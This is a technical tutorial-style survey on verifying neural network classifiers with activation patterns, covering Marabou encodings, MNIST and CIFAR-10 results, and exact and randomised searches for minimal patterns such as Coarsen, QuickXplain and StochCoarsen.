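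Prophecy, the 2025 tool by Gopinath and colleagues, automates this process for on/off rules and for rules with numerical thresholds. It uses Marabou, a verifier based on linear programming, to try to prove each rule within bounds taken from the training data rather than over the rule's whole region. The bounds are the lowest and highest values of each input coordinate and each neuron in the layer, among the training inputs that fit the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of one input, and if that also fails, it fixes the input as well. The final statement covers a single point and cannot fail, so a successful run means little unless the stage at which it succeeded is known.

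Two rules for an MNIST network differed greatly in how hard they were to verify. A rule for the digit 5, with numerical thresholds, fitted 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it at the first stage in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2, with on and off states in a layer of 32 neurons, fitted 917 training images. In a 20-minute attempt, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The rule for 5 had an advantage because it constrains a layer of ten neurons that appear to be the class scores.

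Prophecy can also extract rules from models far beyond what a verifier can handle. For example, it extracted rules for when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly classifies an image of a car or truck. The best rule was right for every training image that satisfied it, but for only 67% of the new images that did.

### Giving a pattern to a verifier

Verifiers for ReLU networks need few changes to work with patterns. Marabou represents each hidden neuron by its weighted sum z and its output v, linked by v = max(z, 0). Geng and colleagues replace this link for every constrained neuron:

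- for an "on" neuron, v = z and z ≥ 0;
- for an "off" neuron, v = 0 and z ≤ 0.

Free neurons keep the original link. To check ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ for class 1 in the four-neuron network, the verifier receives the system

a = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0,

b = 0, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0,

c = max(0.5a − 0.2b, 0),

d = max(−0.5a + 0.1b, 0),

y₁ = c − d, y₂ = d − c,

y₂ ≥ y₁.

The last line negates the desired conclusion. Because b is 0 and a is not negative, c equals 0.5a and d is 0. The scores are then 0.5a and −0.5a, so the last line can hold only if a = 0.

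Such solutions exist, for example at (−1, −1), but they are not real counterexamples. The weighted sum of a is exactly zero there, so a is off and the input does not fit the pattern. They appear because linear programming uses "at least" and "at most" constraints, so the encoding includes the boundary where an "on" neuron's sum is zero. A proof is still valid because it covers slightly more than the pattern region, but a counterexample has to be checked by running the input through the network and reading off the neuron states.

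Geng and colleagues use a strict inequality, y₂ > y₁, for the negated conclusion in the slides for their 2023 talk. The system above then has no solution, but this proves only that class 2 never scores higher than class 1. It doesn't rule out ties.

For a network with ten classes, the verifier solves one such system for each of the nine other classes. Every constrained neuron makes the task easier, because the verifier no longer has to consider both of the neuron's states. The 751-neuron pattern for the digit 0 leaves only 273 ReLUs free.

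### Three properties to prove

Geng and colleagues check three properties of mined patterns. The first, which they call NAP robustness, is that the pattern is verified, so every input in its region gets the pattern's class.

The second property, NAP-augmented robustness, requires the same only for inputs that also lie in an input ball. For a reference image x of class k, it states that

F(x′)ₖ − F(x′)ⱼ > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) ∩ R(P) and every class j ≠ k.

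This property is weaker than both the first property and ordinary robustness on the ball, because it allows adversarial examples that do not fit the pattern.

The third property, non-ambiguity, is that no input fits the patterns of two different classes, so R(Pₖ) and R(Pⱼ) have no input in common. Often this needs no verifier. If one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, no input can fit both. (One sentence in the 2023 paper says that the property fails in this case, but the results section correctly counts it as a trivial success.)

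Two regions can also be disjoint without such a direct conflict. In a small example from the paper's appendix, with inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0 and 0.3, one pattern requires 0.1x₀ − 0.6x₁ to be positive, and the other requires 4.2x₀ − 4.2x₁ to be at most zero. An input that fits both would need x₀ > 6x₁ and x₀ ≤ x₁, which is impossible because neither input can be negative. In a large network, a verifier has to find such contradictions from the constraints of both patterns, with no condition on the output.

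If the first property is proved for two classes, the third also holds for that pair, because the network would have to assign any shared input to both classes. The third property does not imply the first. In the four-neuron network, ⟨1,*,*,*⟩ and ⟨0,*,*,*⟩ have no input in common, but neither pattern is verified for any class, because the first region contains inputs of both classes and the second contains ties.

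### Results on MNIST

In their 2023 MNIST experiments, Geng and colleagues used two fully connected networks from VNN-COMP 2021, one with four layers of 256 neurons and one with six, and limited each Marabou query to ten minutes. The main test used the image of a 1 for which a ball of radius 0.2 had produced no proofs. The table shows how many of the nine other digits Marabou could rule out after they added a mined pattern.

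| Region | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball with ε = 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Same ball and pattern with δ = 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same ball and pattern with δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern with δ = 0.99, whole input space | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the strongest result in the paper. The network classifies every possible image that fits the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from any training image. In the test set, 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 fit the pattern, so a single proof covers 84% of them. The third row follows from the last, because a proof for the whole region holds for any part of it.

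With δ = 1.00, the pattern fits 1,124 of the 1,135 images, but its region is too large. Marabou even found a counterexample for the digit 9, on which it had previously timed out. That input also lies in the plain ball, so the pattern only made it easier to find.

Non-ambiguity also changes sharply between the two thresholds. At δ = 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct, for every pair of digits, an input that fits both digits' patterns. Each such input is a counterexample to at least one of the two patterns, so at most one of the ten patterns can be verified. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input fits two patterns, partly through direct conflicts between patterns and partly with Marabou.

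They also took seven reference images, six for the four-layer network and one for the six-layer network, for which the competition's balls were known to contain adversarial examples. With δ = 1.00 and a ball of radius 0.05, Marabou proved all nine statements for only one image, which was on the four-layer network. For the other five images on that network, it proved 24 of the 45 statements, found counterexamples to ten and timed out on eleven. For the image on the six-layer network, it timed out on all nine.

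With δ = 0.99, verification succeeded fully for the same seven images at radius 0.05 and for six of them at radius 0.3. The exception was an image of a 9 on the four-layer network, where Marabou proved three statements, timed out on five and found an input that the network classifies as a 4. This input fits the pattern for 9, so that pattern cannot be verified over the whole input space, and the success with the digit 1 does not extend to every digit at the same threshold.

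These proofs show only that the adversarial examples in the original balls do not fit the pattern. The examples still exist, so the balls are still not robust.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and a 30-minute time limit. They again chose seven images with known adversarial examples. Following the competition's benchmark, they tested each image against only one wrong class, the next in the list. They state that no pattern exists at δ = 1.00, presumably because no neuron had the same state on every training image of a class. The table shows how many of the seven images Marabou found a proof for.

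| δ | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the remaining attempts ended in counterexamples, and one image failed at every setting. Four attempts timed out, but the results of all four follow from monotonicity. Two were at ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.95, for images that Marabou verified at the same δ in the larger ball of radius 0.12, so the true count in that cell is four. The statements in the other two attempts are false, because there is a counterexample in a smaller ball or for a finer pattern.

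Geng and colleagues describe the three proofs at ε = 0.12 as a tenfold increase in the verifiable radius, and note that this multiplies the ball's volume by 10³⁰⁷². But the proofs cover only the part of the ball that fits the pattern, which may be far smaller. The pattern at δ = 0.90 is also very restrictive, and on MNIST fewer than 8% of test images fit their own pattern at that threshold.

The definition of the second property raises another doubt. It requires the network to classify the reference image correctly but doesn't require the image to fit the pattern. If the image doesn't fit, the ball and the pattern region may have no input in common, which would make the property trivially true. Anyone repeating the experiment should first check the reference image's neuron states against the pattern to rule this out.

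### When the first pattern fails

If a mined pattern does not verify, the simplest remedy is to lower δ, and a counterexample helps to choose the new value. Each neuron's agreement, the share of the class's training images that put it in its more common state, is already known from mining. The new δ should be no higher than the highest agreement among the neurons that the counterexample puts in their less common state. If that agreement is 98.3%, any δ above 0.983 leaves the counterexample in the region, so verification must fail. Finding this limit takes one run of the network and no verifier call. However, the new pattern may have other counterexamples, and each reduction in δ lowers coverage.

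Lowering δ can also help after a timeout, since it leaves the verifier fewer free ReLUs. But when δ is just above 0.5, nearly every neuron is constrained to its more common state, and the region may contain no real image. Geng and colleagues note that even the finest mined pattern may fail.

The alternative is to keep the pattern and add an input ball. Geng and colleagues start with the largest radius they can hope to verify and reduce it as needed. If the network classifies the reference image correctly and without a tie, some radius always makes the statement true, because the scores change continuously with the input.

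Lowering δ requires one proof per class, and a verified pattern covers any new image whose neuron states fit it. Adding a ball limits the proof to images near one reference image, so a new image outside the ball needs another proof even if it fits the pattern. For a specification meant to cover unseen images, it makes sense to lower δ first and add a ball only when the remaining coverage becomes too small. A search can later remove many of the neurons that the lower δ added to the pattern, which recovers some of the lost coverage.

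## Exact search for a minimal pattern

A mined pattern for an MNIST digit constrains more than 700 of the network's 1,024 hidden neurons, and mining does not check whether the proof needs all of them. Once the pattern verifies, a search can free neurons and rerun the verifier each time to check whether the proof still holds. The searches below are exact, meaning they rely on proofs and counterexamples rather than estimates. If every verifier call returns one or the other, most of these searches end in a minimal pattern. One search frees whole layers at once, and its result is minimal only among closed patterns.

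### What the search looks for

Suppose the mined pattern verifies and constrains k neurons. The search can drop any of these constraints, but it never constrains a new neuron or reverses a state, so there are 2ᵏ possible patterns.

In their 2025 paper, Geng and colleagues look for a pattern such that every strictly coarser pattern fails to verify. Their formula omits the condition that the pattern itself must verify. Without that condition, the pattern with no constraints would always qualify, because no pattern is coarser. By monotonicity, minimality can be checked by freeing each constrained neuron on its own. Every strictly coarser pattern frees at least one of these neurons, and if the proof fails when only that neuron is freed, it also fails when others are freed as well.

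Geng and colleagues accept any minimal pattern as a solution, even if it is not a smallest one, like ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ in the four-neuron network.

A pattern can be minimal even if its region is empty. In the same network, no input fits ⟨*,0,*,1⟩, because d can be on only if b is on. The pattern therefore counts as verified for class 1, and it is minimal because freeing b admits inputs of class 2 and freeing d admits ties. A search that starts from a pattern whose region contains a real image cannot end with an empty region, since freeing neurons never removes the image.

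### Freeing one neuron at a time

The simplest exact search is Coarsen, from the 2025 paper:

1. Verify the mined pattern. If it fails, stop, because every coarser pattern fails too.
2. Take the next constrained neuron and change its state to a star.
3. Call the verifier. After a proof, leave the neuron free. After a counterexample, restore its old state.
4. Go back to step 2 until every constrained neuron has had its turn.

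This takes k + 1 calls, or 752 for a mined pattern with 751 constrained neurons. Each call checks one whole pattern, which can involve up to nine systems of constraints on a ten-class network. At one minute per call, the search would take about twelve and a half hours.

A single pass is enough because, by monotonicity, a neuron that the search has restored cannot be freed later, even after other neurons have changed. Suppose the search restored neuron i because the current pattern Q failed without it. From then on, the search only frees neurons, so the final pattern F is equal to Q or coarser. F without i is then equal to Q without i or coarser, and since Q without i fails, F without i fails too. The same argument applies to every neuron that F still constrains, so F is minimal. Geng and colleagues state this result, but their short proof omits this argument.

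The same kind of search can go wrong for properties that are not monotone. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task while the remaining parts have fixed or otherwise controlled values. They give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

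where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the result is always x₂.

A pass from v₁ to v₆ removes only v₆, because removing any of the first five components changes the result. Yet v₁ alone computes x₂. The pass misses this because the property is not monotone, since adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the computation. This can't happen with activation patterns, because an extra constraint only removes inputs from the region.

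Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which correspond to patterns as follows.

| Grade | Condition on a working set | For activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular element breaks it | weaker than minimal |
| Locally minimal | removing any single element breaks it | minimal |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of elements breaks it | minimal |
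| Cardinally minimal | no working set has fewer elements | smallest |

The two middle grades, local and subset minimality, coincide for patterns because of monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass reaches subset minimality whenever the property is monotone. For circuits in general, the two grades differ, and even local minimality can require a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components.

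### The order decides which pattern comes out

The table shows Coarsen on the four-neuron network, starting from ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ and testing the neurons in two different orders.

| Test | Order a, b, c, d | Answer | Order c, d, a, b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨*,0,1,0⟩ | proved | ⟨1,0,*,0⟩ | proved |
| 2 | ⟨*,*,1,0⟩ | proved | ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ | proved |
| 3 | ⟨*,*,*,0⟩ | counterexample (−1, 0) | ⟨*,0,*,*⟩ | counterexample (−1, 0) |
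| 4 | ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ | proved | ⟨1,*,*,*⟩ | counterexample (4, 3) |
| Final pattern | ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ | size 1 | ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ | size 2 |

Both runs take five calls, including the check of the starting pattern, and both results are minimal. The results differ because constraining c alone is sufficient, and so is constraining a and b together. If the search tests c while a and b are still constrained, it can free c, and then a and b must stay constrained. If it tests a or b before c, it can free that neuron, and then c must stay constrained. The position of d makes no difference. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 put c before both a and b and lead to ⟨1,0,*,*⟩, while the other 16 lead to ⟨*,*,1,*⟩.

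The search is more likely to remove a neuron's constraint if it tests that neuron early, because more of the other constraints are still in place. It can reach any minimal pattern coarser than the starting pattern by testing the neurons that pattern leaves free before the ones it constrains. Some order therefore finds a smallest pattern, but choosing that order requires already knowing the pattern.

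Geng and colleagues don't specify the order in which Coarsen tests neurons, so anyone who uses it has to choose one. If coverage matters most, it probably makes sense to test the neurons in order of their agreement during mining, from lowest to highest. Constraining a neuron with 99% agreement excludes 1% of the class's training images, while constraining one with 100% agreement excludes none, so the search should try to free the first neuron before freeing others makes that impossible. This order does not guarantee the best coverage. For example, two neurons may exclude the same images, in which case freeing only one of them does not increase coverage.

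The search can also go layer by layer. In the example, testing the first layer first gave the pattern with the larger region. However, freeing an early neuron makes the verifier's task harder, because later weighted sums then depend on a ReLU whose state is not fixed. If the search starts from a full pattern and frees the last layer first, the pattern stays closed as long as the earlier layers remain constrained, so its region remains convex.

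### Freeing whole layers first

Gopinath's group used a search of this second kind in 2019. It starts from the full pattern of a single input that the network assigns to the desired class. If the proof succeeds for that pattern, the search removes the constraints on the entire last hidden layer, then on the layer before it, and so on until a proof fails. Gopinath and colleagues call the layer that caused the failure the critical layer. The search restores its constraints and tests its neurons one by one, while all earlier layers stay fully constrained.

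For a network with n layers of at most m neurons each, the search needs at most n + m calls, where n includes the input and output layers. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the limit is 58 calls, while Coarsen would need 301 from the same full pattern. (The pseudocode in the paper stops before it tests the first hidden layer, but the worked example includes that layer, as it must.)

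On the four-neuron network with the input (1, −1), the search frees c and d in one call. It then fails to free a and b, either together or individually, and ends with the pattern ⟨1,0,*,*⟩ after five calls.

This search makes few calls, but the pattern it returns may not be minimal among all patterns. For example, the input (1, 0) has the full pattern ⟨1,1,1,0⟩. Freeing c and d together fails because the region of ⟨1,1,*,*⟩ contains (4, 3), an input of class 2, so the second layer is the critical layer. Within that layer, the search has to keep c but can free d, and it returns ⟨1,1,1,*⟩. This pattern is minimal among closed patterns, which is all that Gopinath and colleagues guarantee, but Coarsen could also free a and b to reach ⟨*,*,1,*⟩.

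The order in which the search tests neurons within the critical layer can change which minimal closed pattern it finds, although Gopinath and colleagues write that this order does not matter because the conditions there are independent. Every order ends in a minimal closed pattern, but if two neurons in the layer had identical weights and the proof needed one of them, the search would free whichever it tested first.

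### Fewer calls by splitting the list

A search can also free groups of neurons other than layers at once. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search, which they credit to Federico Adolfi and colleagues, that finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks logarithmic in the number of components. For patterns, the search can put the constrained neurons in a fixed order and look for the longest initial stretch that can be freed together. If freeing the first 200 neurons fails, then by monotonicity freeing the first 300 fails too, so each call halves the range of possible lengths. For 751 neurons, this takes about ten calls.

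At this point, Coarsen, working in the same order, would have met its first failure, so the next neuron in the list has to stay. Repeating the binary search on the rest of the list eventually gives the same result as Coarsen and takes about ten calls for each neuron that stays. This saves calls only if fewer than about 75 of the 751 neurons have to stay.

More refined methods of this kind exist because the problem is much older than its application to neural networks. The general problem is to find a subset that has some monotone property and loses it when any element is removed. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, lists uses in fault diagnosis, product configuration, recommender systems and software verification. A typical example is the search for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of logical conditions that contradict each other but would not if any one were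 removed. Rodler's example has five conditions: "not C", "A or not B", "C or not B", "not A" and "B". One minimal unsatisfiable subset is "B", "not C" and "C or not B", and the other is "B", "not A" and "A or not B".

Minimal patterns fit this description directly. A proof means that the verifier's system of constraints has no solution. The network's equations and the negated conclusion always stay in the system, and the search looks for a minimal group of neuron constraints that makes it unsolvable. Monotonicity holds for the general reason given in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014), which is that an unsolvable system stays unsolvable when constraints are added. In *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae*, Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov treat a family of problems from propositional logic in these terms, including minimal models and minimal unsatisfiable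 subsets.

The best-known general method is QuickXplain. Junker (2004) designed it to explain why a set of requirements cannot all hold, and it works with any solver. It splits the list of elements in half and checks whether the first half is enough by itself. If so, that one call frees the entire second half, and the search continues in the first. If not, the method keeps the first half constrained while it finds the necessary elements of the second. It then keeps only those elements constrained while it searches the first half. It repeats this process on each half until only single elements are left.

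With the list c, d, a, b, QuickXplain first checks the starting pattern ⟨1,0,1,0⟩. It then checks ⟨*,*,1,0⟩, and the proof succeeds, so it frees a and b together. Next it checks ⟨*,*,1,*⟩, which also succeeds, and frees d. Only c is left, and it must stay because a pattern with no constraints fails. The search takes three calls, compared with five for Coarsen. With the list a, b, c, d, QuickXplain takes four calls and ends in ⟨1,0,*,*⟩.

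Coarsen tends to free the neurons it tests first, whereas QuickXplain tends to keep the elements at the front of the list. Junker used this to let people rank their requirements, so that the explanation contains the important ones. Someone searching for a pattern could similarly put the neurons with the highest agreement first.

The saving depends on how many neurons the final pattern keeps. If it keeps s of k neurons, then at each level of splitting at most s blocks contain a neuron that stays. Only these blocks lead to further splits, so the number of calls is at most about 2s·log₂k, or roughly 200 for k = 751 and s = 10. If most of the neurons have to stay, the method examines nearly every block, and the number of calls can approach 1,500, about twice as many as Coarsen makes. The minimal patterns that Geng and colleagues found on MNIST keep about two thirds of the mined constraints, so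 Coarsen is probably the better choice there.

QuickXplain uses only the solver's yes-or-no answers. Rodler contrasts it with methods that use information about the solver's reasoning, such as a theorem prover's record of which statements it used to derive a contradiction. If a neural network verifier kept such a record, a search could free every neuron whose constraint the proof did not use, which could save many calls. Counterexamples also provide more information than a "no" answer alone.

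### The same search on input features

Researchers also use this kind of search to explain individual predictions. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a set of input features, such as pixels, is a sufficient explanation if holding them fixed keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary within a small ball. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A verifier checks each candidate, and the search repeats until it reaches a minimal set.

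Gopinath and colleagues combined the two kinds of search on an ACAS Xu network. They took a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" and an input that matched it, then dropped conditions on the input one by one as long as the rest still guaranteed the pattern. The speeds of the two aircraft turned out to be irrelevant when the distance between them and both angles were fixed. Domain experts confirmed that this property of the system was valid and previously unknown to them.

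### Disagreement sets

Coarsen and QuickXplain both stop at a minimal pattern, which may be much larger than the smallest one. The inputs that a pattern has to exclude determine which minimal patterns exist. For class 1, an input has to be excluded, and counts as wrongly classified, unless class 1 alone has the highest score. The excluded inputs therefore include adversarial examples and ties, but also ordinary inputs of other classes. For the digit 1, they include every image that the network recognises as a 7.

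For a wrongly classified input x, the disagreement set D(x) contains the constrained neurons of the starting pattern whose required state x contradicts. Suppose a coarser pattern keeps the set K of constrained neurons. Then x lies in its region exactly if x agrees with every neuron in K, meaning that K and D(x) have no neuron in common. The pattern therefore verifies exactly if

K ∩ D(x) ≠ ∅ for every wrongly classified input x.

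A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. Verified patterns correspond to the hitting sets for the collection of disagreement sets, minimal patterns to the minimal hitting sets, and smallest patterns to the smallest hitting sets. Although there are infinitely many inputs, there are at most 2ᵏ disagreement sets.

In the four-neuron network, the wrongly classified inputs produce four full patterns. The table compares them with the starting pattern ⟨1,0,1,0⟩.

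| Full pattern | Example | Result | Disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0,0,0,0⟩ | (−1, 0) | tie | {a, c} |
| ⟨0,1,0,1⟩ | (0, 1) | class 2 | {a, b, c, d} |
| ⟨1,1,0,0⟩ | (2, 1) | tie | {b, c} |
| ⟨1,1,0,1⟩ | (4, 3) | class 2 | {b, c, d} |

Since c is in all four sets, {c} is a hitting set. A hitting set without c must contain a to hit the first row and b to hit the third, and {a, b} also hits the other two. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {c} and {a, b}, which correspond to ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ and ⟨1,0,*,*⟩. These are the only minimal patterns coarser than ⟨1,0,1,0⟩, so Coarsen returns one of them whatever the order of testing.

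Only {a, c} and {b, c} affect this result. The two larger sets both contain {b, c}, so any pattern that hits {b, c} also hits them. In general, wrongly classified inputs that disagree with the starting pattern on few neurons restrict the choice the most.

Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components that includes at least one member of every working circuit. For patterns, this is a group of neurons that cannot all be freed at once. They prove that, for monotone properties, a smallest circuit is a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets, and a smallest blocking set is a smallest hitting set of the working circuits. In the example, the minimal blocking sets are {a, c} and {b, c}, which are also the minimal hitting sets of {c} and {a, b}.

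Disagreement sets can also save verifier calls in Coarsen. A program can store the set from every counterexample the verifier returns. Before asking the verifier whether another neuron can be freed, it checks whether the remaining constrained neurons still hit every stored set. If they miss one, its counterexample lies in the new region, so the neuron must stay constrained and the program can skip the call. Training images that the network assigns to other digits supply many such sets before the first call, since each image needs only one pass through the network.

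### Finding a smallest pattern

The most direct way to find a smallest pattern is to try the small ones first. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, call this search Refine. After verifying the mined pattern, it frees everything and tries all patterns with one constrained neuron, then all patterns with two, and so on. The first pattern that verifies is a smallest one, because all smaller patterns have already failed. (Anyone who implements the printed pseudocode should reset the pattern before each new combination. As printed, it resets only when the size changes, so constraints from earlier combinations pile up.)

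On the four-neuron network, Refine tries ⟨1,*,*,*⟩ and ⟨*,0,*,*⟩ before it succeeds with ⟨*,*,1,*⟩. With N neurons to choose from, it may need 2ᴺ − 1 calls, so it is impractical for larger networks unless a very small pattern exists. For example, a mined pattern with 751 constrained neurons has 281,625 coarser patterns of size two, about 70 million of size three, and about 10²² of size ten.

The hitting-set view leads to a search that does not have to go through all these patterns. It keeps a list of disagreement sets, which is empty at the start:

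1. Find a smallest set K of neurons that hits every set in the list.
2. Ask the verifier about the pattern that constrains exactly the neurons in K.
3. If the answer is a proof, stop. The pattern is a smallest one.
4. If the answer is a counterexample, add its disagreement set to the list and return to step 1.

The result in step 3 is a smallest pattern because every verified pattern must hit all the disagreement sets, including those in the list, and K is a smallest set that hits those in the list. The loop terminates because each counterexample to K has a disagreement set that K misses. This set cannot already be in the list, since K hits every set there, and there are only finitely many sets to add.

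On the four-neuron network, the list starts empty, so the loop first checks ⟨*,*,*,*⟩. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample (−1, 0), which adds {a, c} to the list. Now {a} and {c} each hit every set in the list. If the loop tries {a}, the verifier may return (4, 3) as a counterexample to ⟨1,*,*,*⟩, which adds {b, c, d}. Only c is in both sets, so the loop tries {c}, and the pattern ⟨*,*,1,*⟩ verifies. The loop has made three verifier calls and found only two of the four disagreement sets.

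On a large network, the early rounds should be easy. Patterns with few constraints have large regions that often contain ordinary images of other classes, so a program can start with the disagreement sets of such images and of known adversarial examples. Later rounds are harder because a counterexample that disagrees with the starting pattern on hundreds of neurons rules out few candidates, and the loop may need an enormous number of rounds. Shrinking each new set before adding it can help. The program looks for a smaller group of the set's neurons that it still cannot free all at once, and each attempt requires another verifier call.

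Hadad and colleagues propose a method for circuits that collects blocking sets without using counterexamples. It removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records which removals break the behaviour. It then computes a smallest hitting set of those groups and checks whether that set works. The checks within one group size are independent, so many computers can share them. For the 751 constrained neurons of a mined pattern, however, testing all pairs could take up to 281,625 calls.

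### The cost of a guaranteed smallest pattern

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and a simple construction shows that finding a smallest pattern is hard too. The construction uses vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a map where each road joins two towns, the problem is to choose the fewest towns such that every road has at least one end in a chosen town. The corresponding ReLU network has one input xᵢ and one first-layer neuron hᵢ = σ(xᵢ) for each town i. The score for class 1 is the smallest of the sums hᵢ + hⱼ over all roads between towns i and j, and the score for class 2 is always zero. Later neurons can compute the minimum, since min(s, t) = s − σ(s − t).

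The starting pattern requires all the first-layer neurons to be on and leaves the later ones free. The network predicts class 1 if and only if every road has at least one end whose neuron is on, so a coarser pattern can be verified exactly when it still requires the neuron for at least one end of every road to be on. A smallest verified pattern therefore corresponds to a smallest set of towns that includes an end of every road. Checking a single pattern is easy in this network because it only takes one pass through the list of roads. Choosing which pattern to check is hard, and a faster verifier would not help with that.

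In general, verification is hard as well. A pattern is verified if every input in its region receives the right class. To show that a verified pattern with at most s constrained neurons exists, even someone who guessed the right pattern would still have to prove this for every such input.

The towns and roads also show that a minimal pattern can be much larger than a smallest one. If one central town has roads to 100 others and there are no other roads, the smallest pattern constrains only the central town's neuron. But if Coarsen tests that neuron first, it frees that neuron and has to keep the other 100, which also form a minimal pattern. There can be too many minimal patterns to list. If 100 towns form 50 separate pairs, each joined by one road, every minimal pattern keeps one town from each pair, so there are 2⁵⁰ minimal patterns.

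These are worst cases, and Hadad and colleagues point out that modern solvers can often find smallest hitting sets efficiently in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard. The loop is useful even if it does not finish, because the size of K in any round is a lower bound on the size of every verified pattern coarser than the starting pattern. If Coarsen has found a pattern with 40 constrained neurons and the loop has reached a K with 35, a smallest pattern constrains between 35 and 40 neurons. If K reaches 40, Coarsen's pattern is a smallest one, even if the loop has not yet found a verified pattern itself.

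## Approximate search by random sampling and adversarial examples

Coarsen calls the verifier once for every constrained neuron in the mined pattern, and each call can take minutes. In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed two methods that make far fewer calls. StochCoarsen frees several randomly chosen neurons at once and checks whether the proof still holds. OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons have to stay constrained. Either method can produce a verified pattern, but neither shows that it is minimal.

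### Freeing neurons at random

StochCoarsen works as follows:

1. Verify the mined pattern. If it fails, stop.
2. Keep each constrained neuron of the current pattern with probability θ, independently of the others, and free the rest.
3. Call the verifier. After a proof, continue from the new, smaller pattern. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the pattern has at most s constrained neurons.

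The user supplies s, which is meant to be the size of a minimal pattern.

Suppose the search on the four-neuron network starts from ⟨1,0,1,0⟩ with s = 2, and the first sample keeps b and c. The verifier proves ⟨\*,0,1,\*⟩ for class 1, so a single call frees two neurons. The search stops because the pattern has reached size 2, but the pattern is not minimal, since ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩ also verifies.

(The printed pseudocode draws a new sample after each failure and compares its size with s before calling the verifier. The search could therefore end with a pattern that nobody has verified. An implementation should return the last pattern that passed.)

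The method comes from program analysis. In *Learning Minimal Abstractions*, Liang, Tripp and Naik (2011) worked with a tool that proves Java programs free of data races, which are errors where two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it. The tool can examine each of thousands of places in a program either roughly or in detail. Extra detail can only add proofs, but it slows the analysis, so Liang and colleagues looked for a minimal set of places that need the extra detail.

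Their algorithm, ActiveCoarsen, samples like StochCoarsen until at most s + 1 elements remain, then tests those one at a time, as Coarsen does. This final scan makes the result minimal. In the example above, it would free b, fail to free c, and end with ⟨\*,\*,1,\*⟩. StochCoarsen's pseudocode has no such scan, but Geng and colleagues state a theorem that StochCoarsen finds a minimal pattern, and their proof includes the calls the scan would need.

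### Choosing the sampling probability

Lowering θ frees more neurons per sample, but it reduces the share of samples that pass verification from a majority to a minority.

To find the best θ, suppose the current pattern has n constrained neurons and some coarser pattern Q with s constrained neurons is verified. A sample keeps each of Q's neurons with probability θ, so it keeps all of them with probability θˢ. A sample that keeps them all is Q or a finer pattern, so by monotonicity it is also verified. The search therefore needs at most 1/θˢ samples per success on average.

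A sample that keeps all of Q's neurons also keeps a share θ of the other n − s, on average. The surplus over Q thus shrinks by the factor θ with each success, and about ln n / ln(1/θ) successes bring it down to roughly one neuron. Multiplying the two numbers and adding s + 1 calls for the final scan gives the bound

(1/θˢ) · ln n / ln(1/θ) + s + 1.

With x = 1/θ, the part that depends on θ is xˢ / ln x. Its derivative is zero when s · ln x = 1, so the best choice is

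θ = e^(−1/s).

Then θˢ = 1/e, which means that a sample keeps all of Q's neurons about 37% of the time. The search needs at most e ≈ 2.7 samples per success on average, and the expected number of calls is at most

e · s · ln n + s + 1.

The theorem in the 2025 paper begins "With probability θ", where θ is the chance of keeping a neuron, not the chance that the search succeeds.

For n = 751 and s = 10, the best θ is 0.905, which gives a bound of 191 calls. The bound rises to about 9,800 at θ = 0.5, because a sample keeps all ten neurons with probability 1/1,024, and to about 740 at θ = 0.99, because each success removes only about 1% of the surplus neurons.

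Samples verify more than 37% of the time if several different patterns would each be enough for verification. In the four-neuron network with s = 2, θ is about 0.607. A sample there verifies if it keeps c or keeps both a and b, which happens 75% of the time.

### Testing the bound on MNIST

For n = 751, the bound is about 19s + 1. Coarsen needs 752 calls, so the bound is lower only if s is below about 40.

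The programs Liang and colleagues analysed easily met this kind of condition. For one of them, which solves the travelling salesman problem, the analysis had 4,754 adjustable elements, and no statement about the program needed more than 8 of them in detail. With s = 8, the bound is 193 calls, compared with 4,754 for testing the elements one by one. Across all their programs, between 0.4% and 2.3% of the elements were enough to prove everything the most detailed analysis could.

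The MNIST patterns are much less sparse. For the digit 0, Coarsen reduced the mined pattern from 751 constrained neurons to 480, or 64% of the original number. With s = 480, the bound is about 9,100 calls, twelve times as many as Coarsen makes.

Even for small s, the bound of 2.7 · s · ln n calls is only slightly better than QuickXplain's limit of about 2s·log₂n, or 2.9 · s · ln n. QuickXplain also does not require a value for s.

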